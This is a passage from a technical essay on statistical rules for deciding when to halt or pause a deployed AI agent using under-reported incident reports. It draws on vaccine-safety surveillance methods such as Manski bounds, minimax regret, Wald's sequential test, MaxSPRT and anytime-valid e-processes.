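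If the company sends invoices at random to two offices, it is easier to defend the assumption that the agent fails equally often in both. Suppose one office files 5 reports per million and reports 13% to 40% of failures, which implies 12.5 to 38 failures per million. The other files 15 and reports 30% to 76%, which implies 20 to 50. The true rate must lie in both ranges, so it is between 20 and 38. If the ranges didn't overlap, at least one assumption would be wrong.

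Srivastava and Sah suggest applying Manski's bounds to AI incident databases, because the databases over-represent highly visible events. They note that the bounds widen as the share of unreported incidents grows, but they don't calculate any bounds.

### Limits from the reports themselves

The payment company took its range of reporting fractions from vaccine reporting. *Computing limits on medicine risks based on collections of individual case reports* (Caster, Norén and Edwards, 2014) shows how to bound the risk of a side effect without knowing the reporting fraction.

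Their lower limit on the risk of a side effect is the number of reports of it divided by the number of exposures, where an exposure is one course of treatment. The limit holds if there are no more reports than exposures that the side effect followed, because the risk is the number of those exposures divided by all exposures. An analyst who is sure that the reporting fraction is below some figure can raise the limit by dividing it by that figure. This is why ten reports imply at least 13 failures for the payment agent, rather than ten.

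The upper limit is the side effect's share of all reports about the drug. It requires no count of exposures, which makes it attractive for AI systems whose use nobody measures. It rests on two assumptions:

- Patients have, on average, no more than one adverse episode of any kind per exposure. (An episode is a group of symptoms that would go into a single report.)
- People report episodes that include this side effect at least as readily as they report episodes in general.

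The proof starts from

share of reports = (reporting fraction for the side effect × episodes with it) ÷ (overall reporting fraction × all episodes).

The side effect's share of reports is an upper bound on its risk. This share is at least as large as the side effect's share of episodes, because people report it at least as readily as other problems. Its share of episodes is at least as large as the number of episodes with the side effect divided by the number of exposures, because there are no more episodes than exposures. That ratio is at least as large as the risk, because every affected exposure has at least one such episode.

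In an invented example from Caster and colleagues, a million courses of a painkiller lead to 800,000 adverse episodes, 5,000 of which include gut bleeding. Doctors and patients report 2% of all episodes, or 16,000, and 8% of those with bleeding, or 400. The lower limit on the risk of bleeding is therefore 400 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.04%, and the upper limit is 400 ÷ 16,000, or 2.5%. The true risk is 0.49%.

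Caster and colleagues then tried the method on Pandemrix, a vaccine that Finland and Sweden gave to much of their populations during the 2009 influenza pandemic. Doctors later linked it in children and teenagers to narcolepsy, a rare and lifelong sleep disorder. The table uses only reports filed by 15 August 2010, because Caster and colleagues expected that later publicity had increased reporting. The reference rates come from separate epidemiological studies.

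| | Finland (ages 4–19) | Sweden (ages 0–20) |
|---|---|---|
| Narcolepsy reports | 1 | 6 |
| All reports about Pandemrix | 177 | 834 |
| People vaccinated | 688,566 | about 1.6 million |
| Lower limit, per million | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| Reference rate, per million | 67 | 126 |
| Upper limit, per million | 5,650 | 7,190 |

The Finnish study found 46 cases of narcolepsy among 688,566 vaccinated people. The Swedish study found 126 among about a million, but followed people for much longer, which may explain its higher rate. Both rates include people who would have developed narcolepsy without the vaccine, so a decision about the vaccine would need a lower figure.

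The limits contain the reference rate in both countries, but Finland's upper limit is almost 3,900 times its lower one. Those limits also depend on a single report. Without it, both would have been zero despite the 46 cases, because the assumption that people report narcolepsy at least as readily as other problems would have failed. Caster and colleagues also warn that if no patient has the side effect, one mistaken report pushes the lower limit above the true risk. They advise checking reports with whoever sent them when an important decision depends on only a few.

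For rare failures, the upper limit is usually too high to be much use. If the payment company had 1,000 reports about the agent and ten concerned misdirected payments, the upper limit would be 1%, or 10,000 per million. With the same ten reports of misdirected payments, the company would need more than 330,000 reports in total to bring the limit down to 30 per million.

### The worst case and the largest regret

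When the range includes the break-even rate, either action could be wrong, so the operator needs a rule for choosing. Under the *worst-case rule*, which Manski calls maximin, the operator picks the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The clerks cost $1.5 million per million invoices whatever the agent's failure rate, so the operator halts the agent whenever the top of its range is above 30 failures per million. At 7.7 failures per report, three reports imply at most 23 failures per million and four imply at most 31, so the operator halts at the fourth report.

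Under *minimax regret*, the operator picks the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. An action's regret is how much more it costs than the action that would have been best in hindsight. With ten reports, the figures per million invoices are as follows.

| Action | Regret if the agent fails 13 times | Regret if the agent fails 77 times | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the agent | $0 | $2.35 million | $2.35 million |
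| Halt it | $0.84 million | $0 | $0.84 million |

The operator should therefore halt. In general, keeping the agent is most costly at the top of the range and halting it is most costly at the bottom. Halting has the smaller maximum regret if

top of range − break-even > break-even − bottom of range,

which is the same as saying that the midpoint of the range is above break-even. For the payment agent, each report adds 7.7 failures to the top of the range and 1.3 to the bottom, so it adds 4.5 to the midpoint. Six reports put the midpoint at 27 and seven put it at 31.5, so minimax regret halts at seven. An operator who insisted that the whole range be above 30 would wait for 23.

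In the example with two offices, the range is 20 to 38 and the midpoint is 29, so minimax regret would keep the agent on. The reported rate is still ten per million on average, and only the range has changed.

### Halting part of the deployment

The company doesn't have to send every invoice the same way. If it moves a share *h* of the invoices to the clerks, its regret is (1 − *h*) × $2.35 million if the agent is as bad as it could be, and *h* × $0.84 million if it is as good as it could be. Raising *h* lowers one figure and raises the other, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. This gives

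share to halt = (top of range − break-even) ÷ (top of range − bottom of range).

With ten reports, the share is (76.9 − 30) ÷ (76.9 − 13.2), or 74%. The largest possible regret is then $620,000, compared with $842,000 for a full halt. The operator would move only 3% of invoices with four reports, 53% with seven and 89% with fifteen. At 23 reports the whole range is above break-even, so the agent should stop completely.

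Manski gives a more general formula for cases where both options are uncertain. If the clerks' failure rate could be anywhere from 5 to 20 per million, the agent's break-even rate would lie between 25 and 40, and the share to move would drop to 66%.

The formula leaves out some drawbacks of a split. If running both systems side by side costs more than about $222,000 per million invoices, the full halt has the smaller maximum regret. A split can also be unfair. Suppliers won't care whether a clerk or an agent pays them, but patients with the same symptoms may well object if a hospital uses AI to read only some of their scans. If the danger is one catastrophic failure, a split that leaves a quarter of the work with the agent reduces the chance of it but doesn't remove it.

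How much an operator should split also depends on how strongly they dislike large regrets. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) minimises average squared regret, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, and finds that splitting is then always best.

### How the rules perform

The rules so far assume the reported rate is exact. The table below adds noise back for the two agents described earlier. The bad agent fails 60 times per million invoices, with 13% of failures reported, and the sound agent fails 15 times per million, with 76% reported. The operator checks once, after a million invoices. Average waste is the chance of the wrong decision multiplied by its cost over the next million invoices.

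| Rule | Alarm count | Chance of keeping the bad agent | Average waste | Chance of halting the sound agent | Average waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 4 | 5% | $73,000 | 99.6% | $747,000 |
| Minimax regret | 7 | 34% | $508,000 | 94% | $702,000 |
| Averaging, with every reporting fraction equally likely | 11 | 84% | $1,253,000 | 59% | $440,000 |

An alarm count of seven minimizes the maximum regret, since no other count has a lower waste for whichever agent fares worse. That waste is still $702,000 because the example deliberately pairs a bad agent with a sound one that produces more reports, so no alarm count can handle both well.

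Noise is much more damaging to the worst-case rule. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2023) proves that someone who cares only about the worst case should generally choose the option with the known outcome, regardless of the data. Here that option is to halt the agent and use the clerks, which is certain to cost $1.5 million. Any rule that sometimes keeps the agent could cost more on average if the agent is bad enough. Applied strictly, the worst-case rule therefore halts the agent before any reports arrive. It gives an alarm count of four only if the operator treats the reported rate as exact.

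Minimax regret does respond to data, but it doesn't always give one answer. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that, when the range is wide compared with the noise, infinitely many rules can achieve the smallest maximum regret, and two of them can recommend different actions on the same evidence. Their proof assumes normally distributed estimates, so it may not hold exactly for small counts of reports.

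Very wide limits are a more serious problem, because minimax regret halts almost anything when the upper limit is high enough. The midpoint of Finland's limits for narcolepsy is 2,826 per million, about 42 times the reference rate of 67. Suppose health officials had weighed the vaccine's benefits and set the break-even rate at 500 cases per million. Under minimax regret, they would have stopped vaccinating because of one report, or withdrawn the vaccine from 91% of young people if a partial withdrawal were possible. Both would have been false halts, since the reference rate is well below 500. In Sweden, the midpoint is about 29 times the reference rate.

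Taking the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the rate by the same amount, does not reliably repair the rule. It works for Finland, where it gives 91 per million, which is close to 67. But Caster and colleagues also studied coeliac disease, an intestinal disorder, in users of six blood-pressure drugs. For five of those drugs, the logarithmic midpoint calculated from their figures is five to nine times too low, while the ordinary midpoint is within a factor of two of the reference rate.

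The sixth drug, olmesartan, had attracted attention because it had more reports than expected. It had by far the highest limits and the lowest reference rate of the six, and its ordinary midpoint is 11 times too high. Caster and colleagues say that their method doesn't predict where in the range the true risk lies.

### Should the operator guess after all?

A Bayesian would object that minimax regret ignores what the operator knows about which reporting fractions in the range are more likely. Suppose for simplicity that the fraction is either 0.13 or 0.76. With ten reports, the expected failure rate exceeds 30 per million only if the lower fraction has more than a 26% chance of being correct. An operator who puts that chance at 10% expects about 20 failures per million and should keep the agent running. Following minimax regret, the operator would still halt it, at an expected cost of about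 $520,000 per million invoices. The all-or-nothing rule in effect treats the two ends of the range as equally likely, though the operator may have good reason to think otherwise.

Defenders of minimax regret reply that the 10% may be invented. A poor prior usually does less harm as evidence accumulates, but more reports can't correct a prior on the reporting fraction. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) explains that data never change beliefs about where the truth lies within such a range, so the decision depends on the prior even with unlimited data. Two operators with different priors could read the same reports for ten years and still disagree. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) reports that in some economic studies, much of the apparent information from the data came from the prior. The prior made little difference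 where the data left only a narrow range, as for the effects of an oil supply shock.

The advantage of minimax regret is that it offers a guarantee. *Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage* (2023) points out that a decision with a small maximum regret is close to the best one whatever the truth turns out to be. If the payment company halts at ten reports, it can lose at most $842,000 per million invoices by doing so. But the guarantee holds only if the true failure rate is inside the range, and someone had to choose the range. Replacing the payment company's 13% with the 6% typical of drug reactions lowers the minimax-regret alarm count from seven to four, while the alarm count from averaging falls only from 11 to 9. An operator who rejects priors as invented and uses minimax regret instead therefore depends even more on one end of the range, which may be just as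 invented.

A compromise between choosing one prior and choosing none is to use a set of priors. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues, 2024) studies this approach. Suppose the operator can say only that the chance of the lower reporting fraction is between 10% and 40%. Keeping the agent running at ten reports then has an expected regret of at most 40% of $2.35 million, or $940,000, and halting it has one of at most 90% of $842,000, or about $760,000, so the operator should halt. At nine reports, keeping the agent running has the lower maximum expected regret, so the alarm count is ten. Of the rules, this one seems to reflect the operator's knowledge most faithfully when they know something about reporting but not enough for exact probabilities. If they know nothing beyond the range of the reporting fraction, the rule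 becomes ordinary minimax regret.

Some people would rather follow the worst-case rule as a precaution. Their best argument is that one of the two mistakes may be harder to reverse. A health service can resume vaccinations next month, but a child who develops narcolepsy has it for life. The rule also requires no guess about probabilities, and it protects people who never agreed to bear the risk.

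But the worst-case rule is precautionary only when the fallback is predictable. If the clerks' failure rate could be as high as 60 per million, their worst case would be as bad as 80 agent failures. The agent's worst case with ten reports is 77 failures, so the agent would stay on under the worst-case rule. Stopping a vaccine during a pandemic can also do irreversible harm, because some people who miss it may die of the disease.

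It is better to account for irreversible harm by assigning a larger cost to each failure. If the company decides to count a misdirected payment as $100,000 instead of $50,000, the break-even rate falls from 30 to 20 per million and the minimax-regret alarm count falls from seven to five. This makes the company more cautious while still accounting for the cost of the clerks.

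## Checking reports repeatedly as they arrive

The alarm counts so far are for an operator who checks once, after a million invoices. If the agent handles 10,000 invoices a day, that takes 100 days, and an agent that fails 60 times per million would by then have cost $1.5 million more than the clerks. An operator who checks every day can catch such an agent much sooner, but applying the same rule each day will also halt many more sound agents.

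### Why daily checks multiply false halts

Suppose an agent fails 15 times per million invoices, half the break-even rate, and staff report every failure. If the operator checks once, after a million invoices, with an alarm count of 31, the chance of halting the agent is 0.02%. If the operator instead checks after every invoice and scales the alarm count to the number processed so far, one report triggers a halt during the first 33,000 invoices, two reports do up to 67,000, and so on. The chance of eventually halting this sound agent is then 50%, which is its failure rate divided by the break-even rate. Insurers use the same result to calculate the risk that claims will exceed premiums. Most of these false halts come early, since 39% of such agents have a failure in the first 33,000 invoices. If staff report only 13% of failures, the chance of a false halt within the first million invoices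 is 48% with repeated checks, compared with 13.4% with a single check.

The early halts happen because the near-flat prior lets a single early report trigger a halt. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) note in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* that planned repeated checks do not harm someone whose prior expresses real beliefs, but that default priors can cause problems.

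An operator could instead keep the alarm count at 31 until the millionth invoice. Checking early would then do no harm, because the number of reports never falls, so an early check can only bring forward a halt that would have happened anyway. But an agent that fails 60 times per million would run for about 517,000 invoices before reaching 31. The operator also has to decide what to do after the millionth invoice. If the count restarts every million invoices and the reporting fraction is 0.13, a sound agent has a 13.4% chance of being halted in each million, and a 51% chance over five million.

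Scientists make the same mistake when they collect data until a result becomes significant. Ramdas and colleagues cite a well-known study that claimed benefits from "power posing". Its lead author later disavowed the conclusion, partly because the team had tested people in batches of about 25, then 10, then 7, then 5, and checked the effect along the way. In an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted to deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant.

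### Wald's test

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, published a test designed for data that arrive one observation at a time. The *sequential probability ratio test* compares two possible failure rates, here 15 and 60 per million, and keeps a running score of how much better the higher one explains the reports. Peskir and Shiryaev (2000), in *Sequential Testing Problems for Poisson Processes*, give the score for events that follow a Poisson distribution:

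evidence = (high rate ÷ low rate)^reports × e^(−(high rate − low rate) × exposures).

The evidence starts at 1. Each report multiplies it by 60 ÷ 15 = 4, because a report is four times as likely from the bad agent as from the sound one. Between reports it shrinks by 36% for every 10,000 invoices, because a period without reports is more likely with the sound agent.

The operator then chooses two acceptable error rates, say a 5% chance of halting the sound agent and a 10% chance of clearing the bad one. As Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* explains, these rates set two boundaries. The operator halts the agent when the evidence reaches (1 − 0.10) ÷ 0.05 = 18, clears it when the evidence falls to 0.10 ÷ (1 − 0.05) = 0.105, and otherwise keeps watching. The operator therefore halts at the third report if it comes within 28,000 invoices, at the fourth if it comes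 within 59,000, and so on. If the first 50,000 invoices produce no report, the operator clears the agent.

Wald and Wolfowitz proved that if the agent's true failure rate is either of the two being tested, no test with error rates this low needs fewer observations on average. The guarantee doesn't extend to failure rates in between. The evidence from an agent that fails about 32 times per million tends to favor neither rate, so the test takes about 104,000 invoices on average to decide. A wrong decision about such an agent does little harm, because it is so close to break-even.

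The 5% and 10% are conventions, and the boundaries should depend on how bad each of the two mistakes is. Peskir and Shiryaev solve this problem for an observer who incurs a fixed loss per unit of time spent watching, plus a penalty for a wrong decision. The best rule is to halt above one probability, clear below another and keep watching in between. The medical threshold, which applies when someone must decide at once, lies between the two. In one example, a system produces either one or five events per unit of time, and the penalty for either mistake equals the loss from two units of watching. Someone who must decide immediately should halt above 50%, but someone who can keep watching should halt above 70% and clear below 22%.

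Watching is worthwhile only if evidence arrives quickly enough. In this example, the two event rates must differ by more than 1, and they differ by 4. If people reported only 13% of events, the reported rates would differ by 0.52, and the best rule would be to decide immediately. The payment operator has more reason to watch than this model accounts for, because a sound agent saves money in the meantime, but slow reporting still weakens the case for waiting.

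### How under-reporting lengthens the wait

If the operator knows the reporting fraction, the test needs only a small change: multiplying both rates by that fraction. The ratio between the rates stays the same, so a report still multiplies the evidence by 4, but time without reports reduces the evidence more slowly.

Wald's approximation for the average wait divides the average evidence at the decision by the average gain per invoice. Evidence is measured in logarithms so that gains can be added. For the bad agent, the test ends at ln 18 = 2.89 about 90% of the time and at ln 0.105 = −2.25 about 10% of the time, which averages to 2.38. The evidence grows on average by 60 × ln 4 − 45 = 38.2 per million invoices, so the average wait is 2.38 / 38.2 = 0.062 million invoices.

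| | All failures reported | 13% reported |
|---|---|---|
| Halt at the third report if it comes within | 28,000 invoices | 217,000 invoices |
| Clear the agent if there is no report in | 50,000 invoices | 385,000 invoices |
| Average wait for a decision on the bad agent | 62,000 invoices | 479,000 invoices |
| Failures during that wait | about 4 | about 29 |
| Extra cost compared with the clerks | $93,000 | $718,000 |

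So with the same error rates, poor reporting costs the company about 25 more misdirected payments before it reaches a decision.

These waits are slightly too short because the approximation ignores *overshoot*. The evidence quadruples at each report, so it usually jumps past 18 instead of landing on it. *Sequential Tests for Exponential Populations and Poisson Processes* (Haggstrom, 1979) described the exact formulas as computationally intractable and supplied approximations and tables. A modern computer can calculate the exact waits, which are about 74,000 and 569,000 invoices. The overshoot also lowers the chance of a false halt from 5% to about 3%.

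### When the operator has the reporting fraction wrong

The test's error rates hold only if the operator assumes the right reporting fraction. Suppose the operator assumes that staff report every failure, when they actually report 13%. The bad agent then produces 7.8 reports per million invoices, fewer than the 15 the operator expects from a sound one. As a result, the operator clears the bad agent 99.7% of the time, after about 65,000 invoices on average.

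The evidence drifts towards "safe" whenever there are fewer than about 32 reports per million invoices. For an agent that fails 60 times per million, this happens at any reporting fraction below 54%, which includes both 13% and the midpoint of the company's range.

Publicity can cause the opposite mistake by raising the reporting fraction. Suppose 13% of failures are reported and the operator sets the test accordingly, but then a news story about misdirected payments raises the fraction to 76%. A sound agent still fails 15 times per million invoices, but reports rise from about 2 per million to 11.4. If the operator starts a new test after the story and still assumes 13%, it will halt the sound agent 98% of the time, after about 335,000 invoices on average.

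The 2013 jump in Korean reports about the HPV vaccine had a similar effect on statistical methods. In a study by You and colleagues, two of three methods for finding sudden changes in a series flagged the quarter in which the publicity began. The same methods can miss a real deterioration when reports are few. In simulations that started with an average of one report per period, the method that did best overall detected a 50% increase only 7% of the time.

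Better record-keeping can distort a comparison even without any publicity. According to *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, the team that built the monitoring system for the US Vaccine Safety Datalink tested its methods on whooping cough vaccines. The old whole-cell vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its acellular replacement, though earlier studies had led the team to expect the opposite. Recorded seizure rates had been rising strongly over time, most likely because the health plans had become better at collecting data.

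A comparison series can help reveal changes in reporting. If reports of the clerks' mistakes jump in the same week as reports of the agent's, a change in reporting is a more likely explanation than both the clerks and the agent getting worse at once.

### The maximised test used for vaccines

Wald's test requires the operator to name the bad failure rate in advance, and there is seldom a reason to expect exactly 60 per million. The *maximised sequential probability ratio test*, or MaxSPRT, compares the low rate with whichever higher rate fits the reports best. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, say that the Vaccine Safety Datalink uses it to monitor all new childhood vaccines. When reports exceed the expected number, the score, now on a logarithmic scale, is

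evidence = expected reports − actual reports + actual reports × ln(actual reports ÷ expected reports).

If every failure is reported, an agent that fails 15 times per million invoices should produce 1.5 reports on average after 100,000 invoices. Five reports give a score of 2.5, and six give 3.8.

Picking the best-fitting rate after seeing the data exaggerates the evidence, and so does looking many times. To compensate, the analyst sets a higher threshold before surveillance begins. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (2022) describes how to find this threshold by simulation. The analyst generates a million artificial histories of a sound product, calculates the score at every planned look and records the highest score in each history. The threshold is the lowest value that no more than 5% of these highest scores exceed. Kulldorff and Silva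 calculate thresholds exactly. If surveillance ends when a sound agent would have produced 20 reports, and the analyst requires at least three reports before any signal, the threshold is 3.29. The payment operator would therefore get a signal at the sixth report in the first 100,000 invoices.

Requiring a minimum number of reports prevents one very early report from triggering a signal, and it also speeds up detection. Without a minimum, the threshold must be higher throughout to compensate for those early false alarms. For a product with twice the expected risk, Kulldorff and Silva find that raising the minimum from one event to three increases the chance of detection from 92.1% to 93.6% and shortens the average time to a signal. They suggest a minimum of three to six events.

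An operator using this test to decide on halts has to choose the low rate carefully. Vaccine monitors use the normal rate of the illness, because any excess is worth investigating. But a payment agent that fails 25 times per million would eventually trigger a test against 15, even though it is still better than the clerks. Testing against the break-even rate of 30 avoids halting such an agent but takes longer. With the same limit of 20 expected reports and a minimum of three, the test flags the bad agent after an average of 91,000 invoices when the low rate is 15, and 221,000 when it is 30. At a reporting fraction of 0.13, those averages rise to 703,000 and 1.7 million.

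*Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes a trial of the test on the records of about eight million insured Americans over six years. The test detected the known risks of four out of five drugs and gave no signal for two harmless comparison drugs. But these were medical records, so the result is only weak evidence of how the test would perform on voluntary incident reports.

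### Evidence that stays valid whenever one looks

MaxSPRT requires a planned end date, and some versions also require a schedule of checks. Operators of AI systems often have neither. They may check after a complaint, skip a check on a holiday, or extend a trial because the results look promising. *Anytime-valid* methods keep their guarantee no matter when the operator checks or why the operator stops.

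Ramdas and colleagues explain them through betting. A sceptic starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the agent is sound, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. The sceptic can't borrow, so the money never falls below zero. If the agent is sound, no strategy is expected to make a profit, and the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20. A sceptic who reaches $20 has therefore found strong evidence against the claim. An *e-process* is a running score whose expected value at any stopping time is at most 1 if the claim is true.

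Wald's evidence score is an e-process, so an operator who ignores the lower boundary and halts when the score reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever halting an agent that fails 15 times per million, even after decades of daily checks. By Wald's approximation, the bad agent's score reaches 20 after about 78,000 invoices if all failures are reported, and after about 604,000 if 13% are.

To avoid choosing one bad rate, the sceptic can spread the dollar over many. Lindon and Kallus (2024), in *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes*, do this for streams of events such as crash reports and support calls after a software change. In its simplest version, with *n* reports and *L* expected, their score is

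evidence = *n*! × e^*L* ÷ (1 + *L*)^(*n* + 1).

After 100,000 invoices, with 1.5 reports expected, seven reports give a score of 15 and eight give 47. The operator would halt at the eighth report, rather than the sixth as under MaxSPRT. This method needs the two extra reports because it lets the operator look at any time, with no end date.

The same method produces an interval for the failure rate that holds at every moment simultaneously. Ten reports in the first million invoices give a range of about 3 to 23 reports per million, compared with 5 to 18 for a single planned look. If the reporting fraction is between 0.13 and 0.76, the agent's failure rate could be from 4 to 175 per million.

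An e-process can also allow for an unknown reporting fraction, but it can then miss a bad agent whose failures are rarely reported. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) studies monitors that raise an alarm only if no model in a set of plausible ones fits what is happening. For the payment agent, the set would include a sound agent at every reporting fraction from 0.13 to 0.76. To limit false halts across the set, the operator must allow for as many as 11.4 reports per million. A bad agent whose failures are reported 13% of the time produces only 7.8, so the monitor has at most a 5% chance of ever catching it. The operator could instead test for the bad agent and continue only if the evidence rules it out, but the report rates would still overlap, and a sound agent with 76% reporting could run forever without being cleared.

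### Reports that arrive late

All these tests treat silence as evidence of safety. When reports take time to arrive, the most recent silence is partly just delay.

At 10,000 invoices a day, an agent needs five days to process the 50,000 report-free invoices that clear it in Wald's test. If suppliers wait at least a week before complaining about a missing payment, the test will clear every agent, even one that sends every payment to the wrong place.

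One remedy is to wait until the reports are in. Kulldorff and Silva assign each illness to the date when the patient received the drug, and count patients only after the period in which the illness could appear has ended. The payment company would process another 300,000 invoices during a 30-day wait. A bad agent would fail 18 more times in that period and cost $450,000 more than the clerks.

*Nowcasting* estimates the final count from the reports that have arrived so far:

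expected final reports = reports so far ÷ share of reports that usually arrive by this age.

Suppose 20% of past reports arrived within a week of the payment, 50% within 30 days and all within 90 days. If four reports have arrived about payments made 30 days ago, the operator should expect eight in total. In a sequential test, it is simpler to give recent payments less weight. A payment made 30 days ago counts as half an invoice and one made a week ago as a fifth, so a lack of reports about recent payments lowers the evidence for halting only in proportion to the share of reports that would normally have arrived by now.

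Nowcasting assumes that reports now arrive as quickly as they used to. If a new reporting form raises the share that arrives within 30 days from 50% to 80%, an operator who still divides by 0.5 will overestimate the final count by 60% and may halt a sound agent. If staff fall behind with their reports, the operator will underestimate the count. When a company sends many late reports in one batch, as Tesla did, past delays no longer predict how many reports are still to come. Nowcasting also works poorly for very recent payments. If only 20% of reports have arrived, the operator divides by 0.2, so one report gives an estimate of five and no reports gives an estimate of zero. Nowcasting corrects only for late reports, so the operator still has to allow separately for failures that nobody reports.

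Later investigation can also change the count. Silva and Maro (2026), in *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, point out that most sequential tests assume that data already used won't change, but medical records often do. In their example, all four cases of an illness fall in the risky weeks after a vaccination. This would happen by chance only 1.2% of the time, so the test signals. Then one case turns out to belong to a later week, outside the risky period. The chance of at least three of the four cases falling in the risky weeks is 11%, so the test should not have signaled.

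Silva and Maro show that, for Poisson counts, the analyst can add missed events at the next look without increasing false alarms. Events that later prove false are harder to handle. For these, they decide in advance how many might be withdrawn and set the alarm count high enough to limit false alarms even if that many are. The payment operator could do the same, or investigate each report before counting it. In Wald's test, removing one false report divides the evidence score by four, so a score of 18 drops to 4.5 and no longer justifies halting.

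### Tests on AI systems

In deVadoss's simulations, the anytime-valid monitor detected a large increase in the failure rate more often and sooner than a smaller one. When the rate jumped from 2% to 20%, the monitor detected the change in all 2,000 runs, after 55 tasks on average. When the rate rose only to 8%, still four times the original rate, it detected the change in 45% of runs, after 490 tasks on average.

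The monitor in these synthetic runs receives a correct record of every failure immediately. deVadoss lists grading errors and delayed feedback among the study's omissions. If only 13% of failures were reported, a system that failed 20% of the time would appear to fail 2.6% of the time. A monitor set up for full reporting would register a rate close to the healthy 2%.

Researchers who monitor machine-learning models face a similar problem with missing *labels*, the verdicts on whether each output was right. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a method that uses no labels and instead treats growing disagreement among models as a sign that performance is deteriorating. The method performed well on image and healthcare data, but its guarantees depend on assumptions about how the data change, and its detection rates varied noticeably from run to run.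 It is also unlikely to reveal a failure that all the models would make.

Other methods combine a few reliable labels with many that are easier to get. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) cites several, including one from 2026 that uses synthetic labels alongside true ones to bound a model's running risk. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents. Its method bounds the chance that the next task will reveal a kind of failure that testers haven't seen before, and testers can stop whenever the bound is low enough. In an extension, a language model judges some of the outputs, so fewer need a reliable verdict and the guarantee still holds.

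These methods suit an operator who can examine the agent's outputs better than one who only receives reports, because Li and colleagues' basic method samples tasks at random and checks whether each one failed. People also have less experience using these methods on agents than on older kinds of model. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argues for sequential tests and selective labelling in medicine, but acknowledges that its framework does not yet cover language models or agents, whose outputs vary between runs.

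## Pausing before withdrawing: two vaccines halted on early reports

The alarm counts so far lead to a halt of unspecified length. But an operator who pauses the agent for a month can turn it back on, and may know much more by then. A pause can therefore make sense at an expected failure rate too low to justify a withdrawal.

### What a pause has to earn

Suppose, as before, that ten reports per million invoices could mean either 77 or 13 failures, depending on what share of failures staff report, and that the operator gives the higher figure a 10% chance. The expected rate is about 20 failures per million, so permanently replacing the agent would be a mistake. In 30 days, auditors could find out which figure is right while the clerks handle 300,000 invoices.

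Using the clerks for those 30 days gives up an expected saving of $157,000. If the audit exposes a bad agent, though, the company can withdraw it and save $2.35 million on every million invoices after that. With one million invoices still to come, a 10% chance of this is worth $235,000, so the pause pays for itself if the audit costs less than about $78,000. In general, a pause makes sense if

expected loss avoided by deciding later with better data > net cost of the pause.

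The net cost of pausing is the price of the audit plus whatever the operator gives up by using the fallback in the meantime. If the audit is free and a million invoices remain, pausing is worthwhile once the agent is about 8% likely to be bad. At that probability, the expected rate is 18 failures per million, whereas withdrawing the agent is worthwhile only at 30 or more.

This calculation counts everything the auditors learn as a benefit of the pause, which often overstates the pause's value. If they could do the same work in the same 30 days with the agent running, the operator should let it run, because the pause would add no information and the expected rate is below break-even. Only information that would otherwise come later or not at all counts as a benefit of the pause. In this example, pausing is better than auditing the agent while it runs only if that audit would take more than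 97 days. An investigation also has no value, however fast it is, if no plausible finding would change the decision.

A halt stops new exposures too, so the information has to come from past failures. The company can search its accounts for bad payments that nobody reported, and suppliers will keep complaining about old ones. These two sources are a good way to measure the reporting fraction, but they can't show whether a repaired agent works better. That requires new invoices or a realistic test.

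Some pauses are hard to undo. The company may get used to relying on the clerks, or suppliers may refuse to deal with the agent again. If there were a one in four chance that a sound agent would never return, the expected loss would be about $190,000 over the next million invoices, more than the pause could gain. But a pause costs little when the work can wait. If none of the invoices were due for two months, the company could leave them unpaid for 30 days and wouldn't need the clerks.

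### RotaShield: fifteen reports before the rotavirus season

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in young children. In August 1998 the United States licensed RotaShield, the first vaccine against it, for infants to take by mouth in three doses. In trials before licensing, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, in which part of the bowel folds into itself, compared with 1 of 4,633 infants who did not receive the vaccine. The difference was not statistically significant, but the vaccine's leaflet listed intussusception as a possible side effect, and the committee of outside experts that advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines asked for monitoring. According to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) was given a dedicated search term for the condition.

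By 7 July 1999, VAERS had received 15 reports of intussusception in vaccinated infants. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* compared them with the number expected by chance. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses by 1 June, and before the vaccine existed, infants in New York had developed intussusception at a rate of 51 per 100,000 per year. The weeks following those doses add up to about 29,000 years of infant life, so 14 to 16 infants should have fallen ill within a week of a dose by coincidence. VAERS had reports of only 11 such infants vaccinated before June, so taken at face value, the reports gave no sign that the vaccine caused harm.

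CDC pointed out that reporting to VAERS is incomplete, so the real number of cases could be much higher than the 11 reported. Those 11 reports would match the 15 cases expected by chance only if doctors had reported nearly three quarters of the cases they saw. The number of doses was also uncertain. *Intussusception, Rotavirus, and Oral Vaccines* (Peter and Myers, 2002) puts it at about 1 million, which would lower the number of cases expected by chance to about 10.

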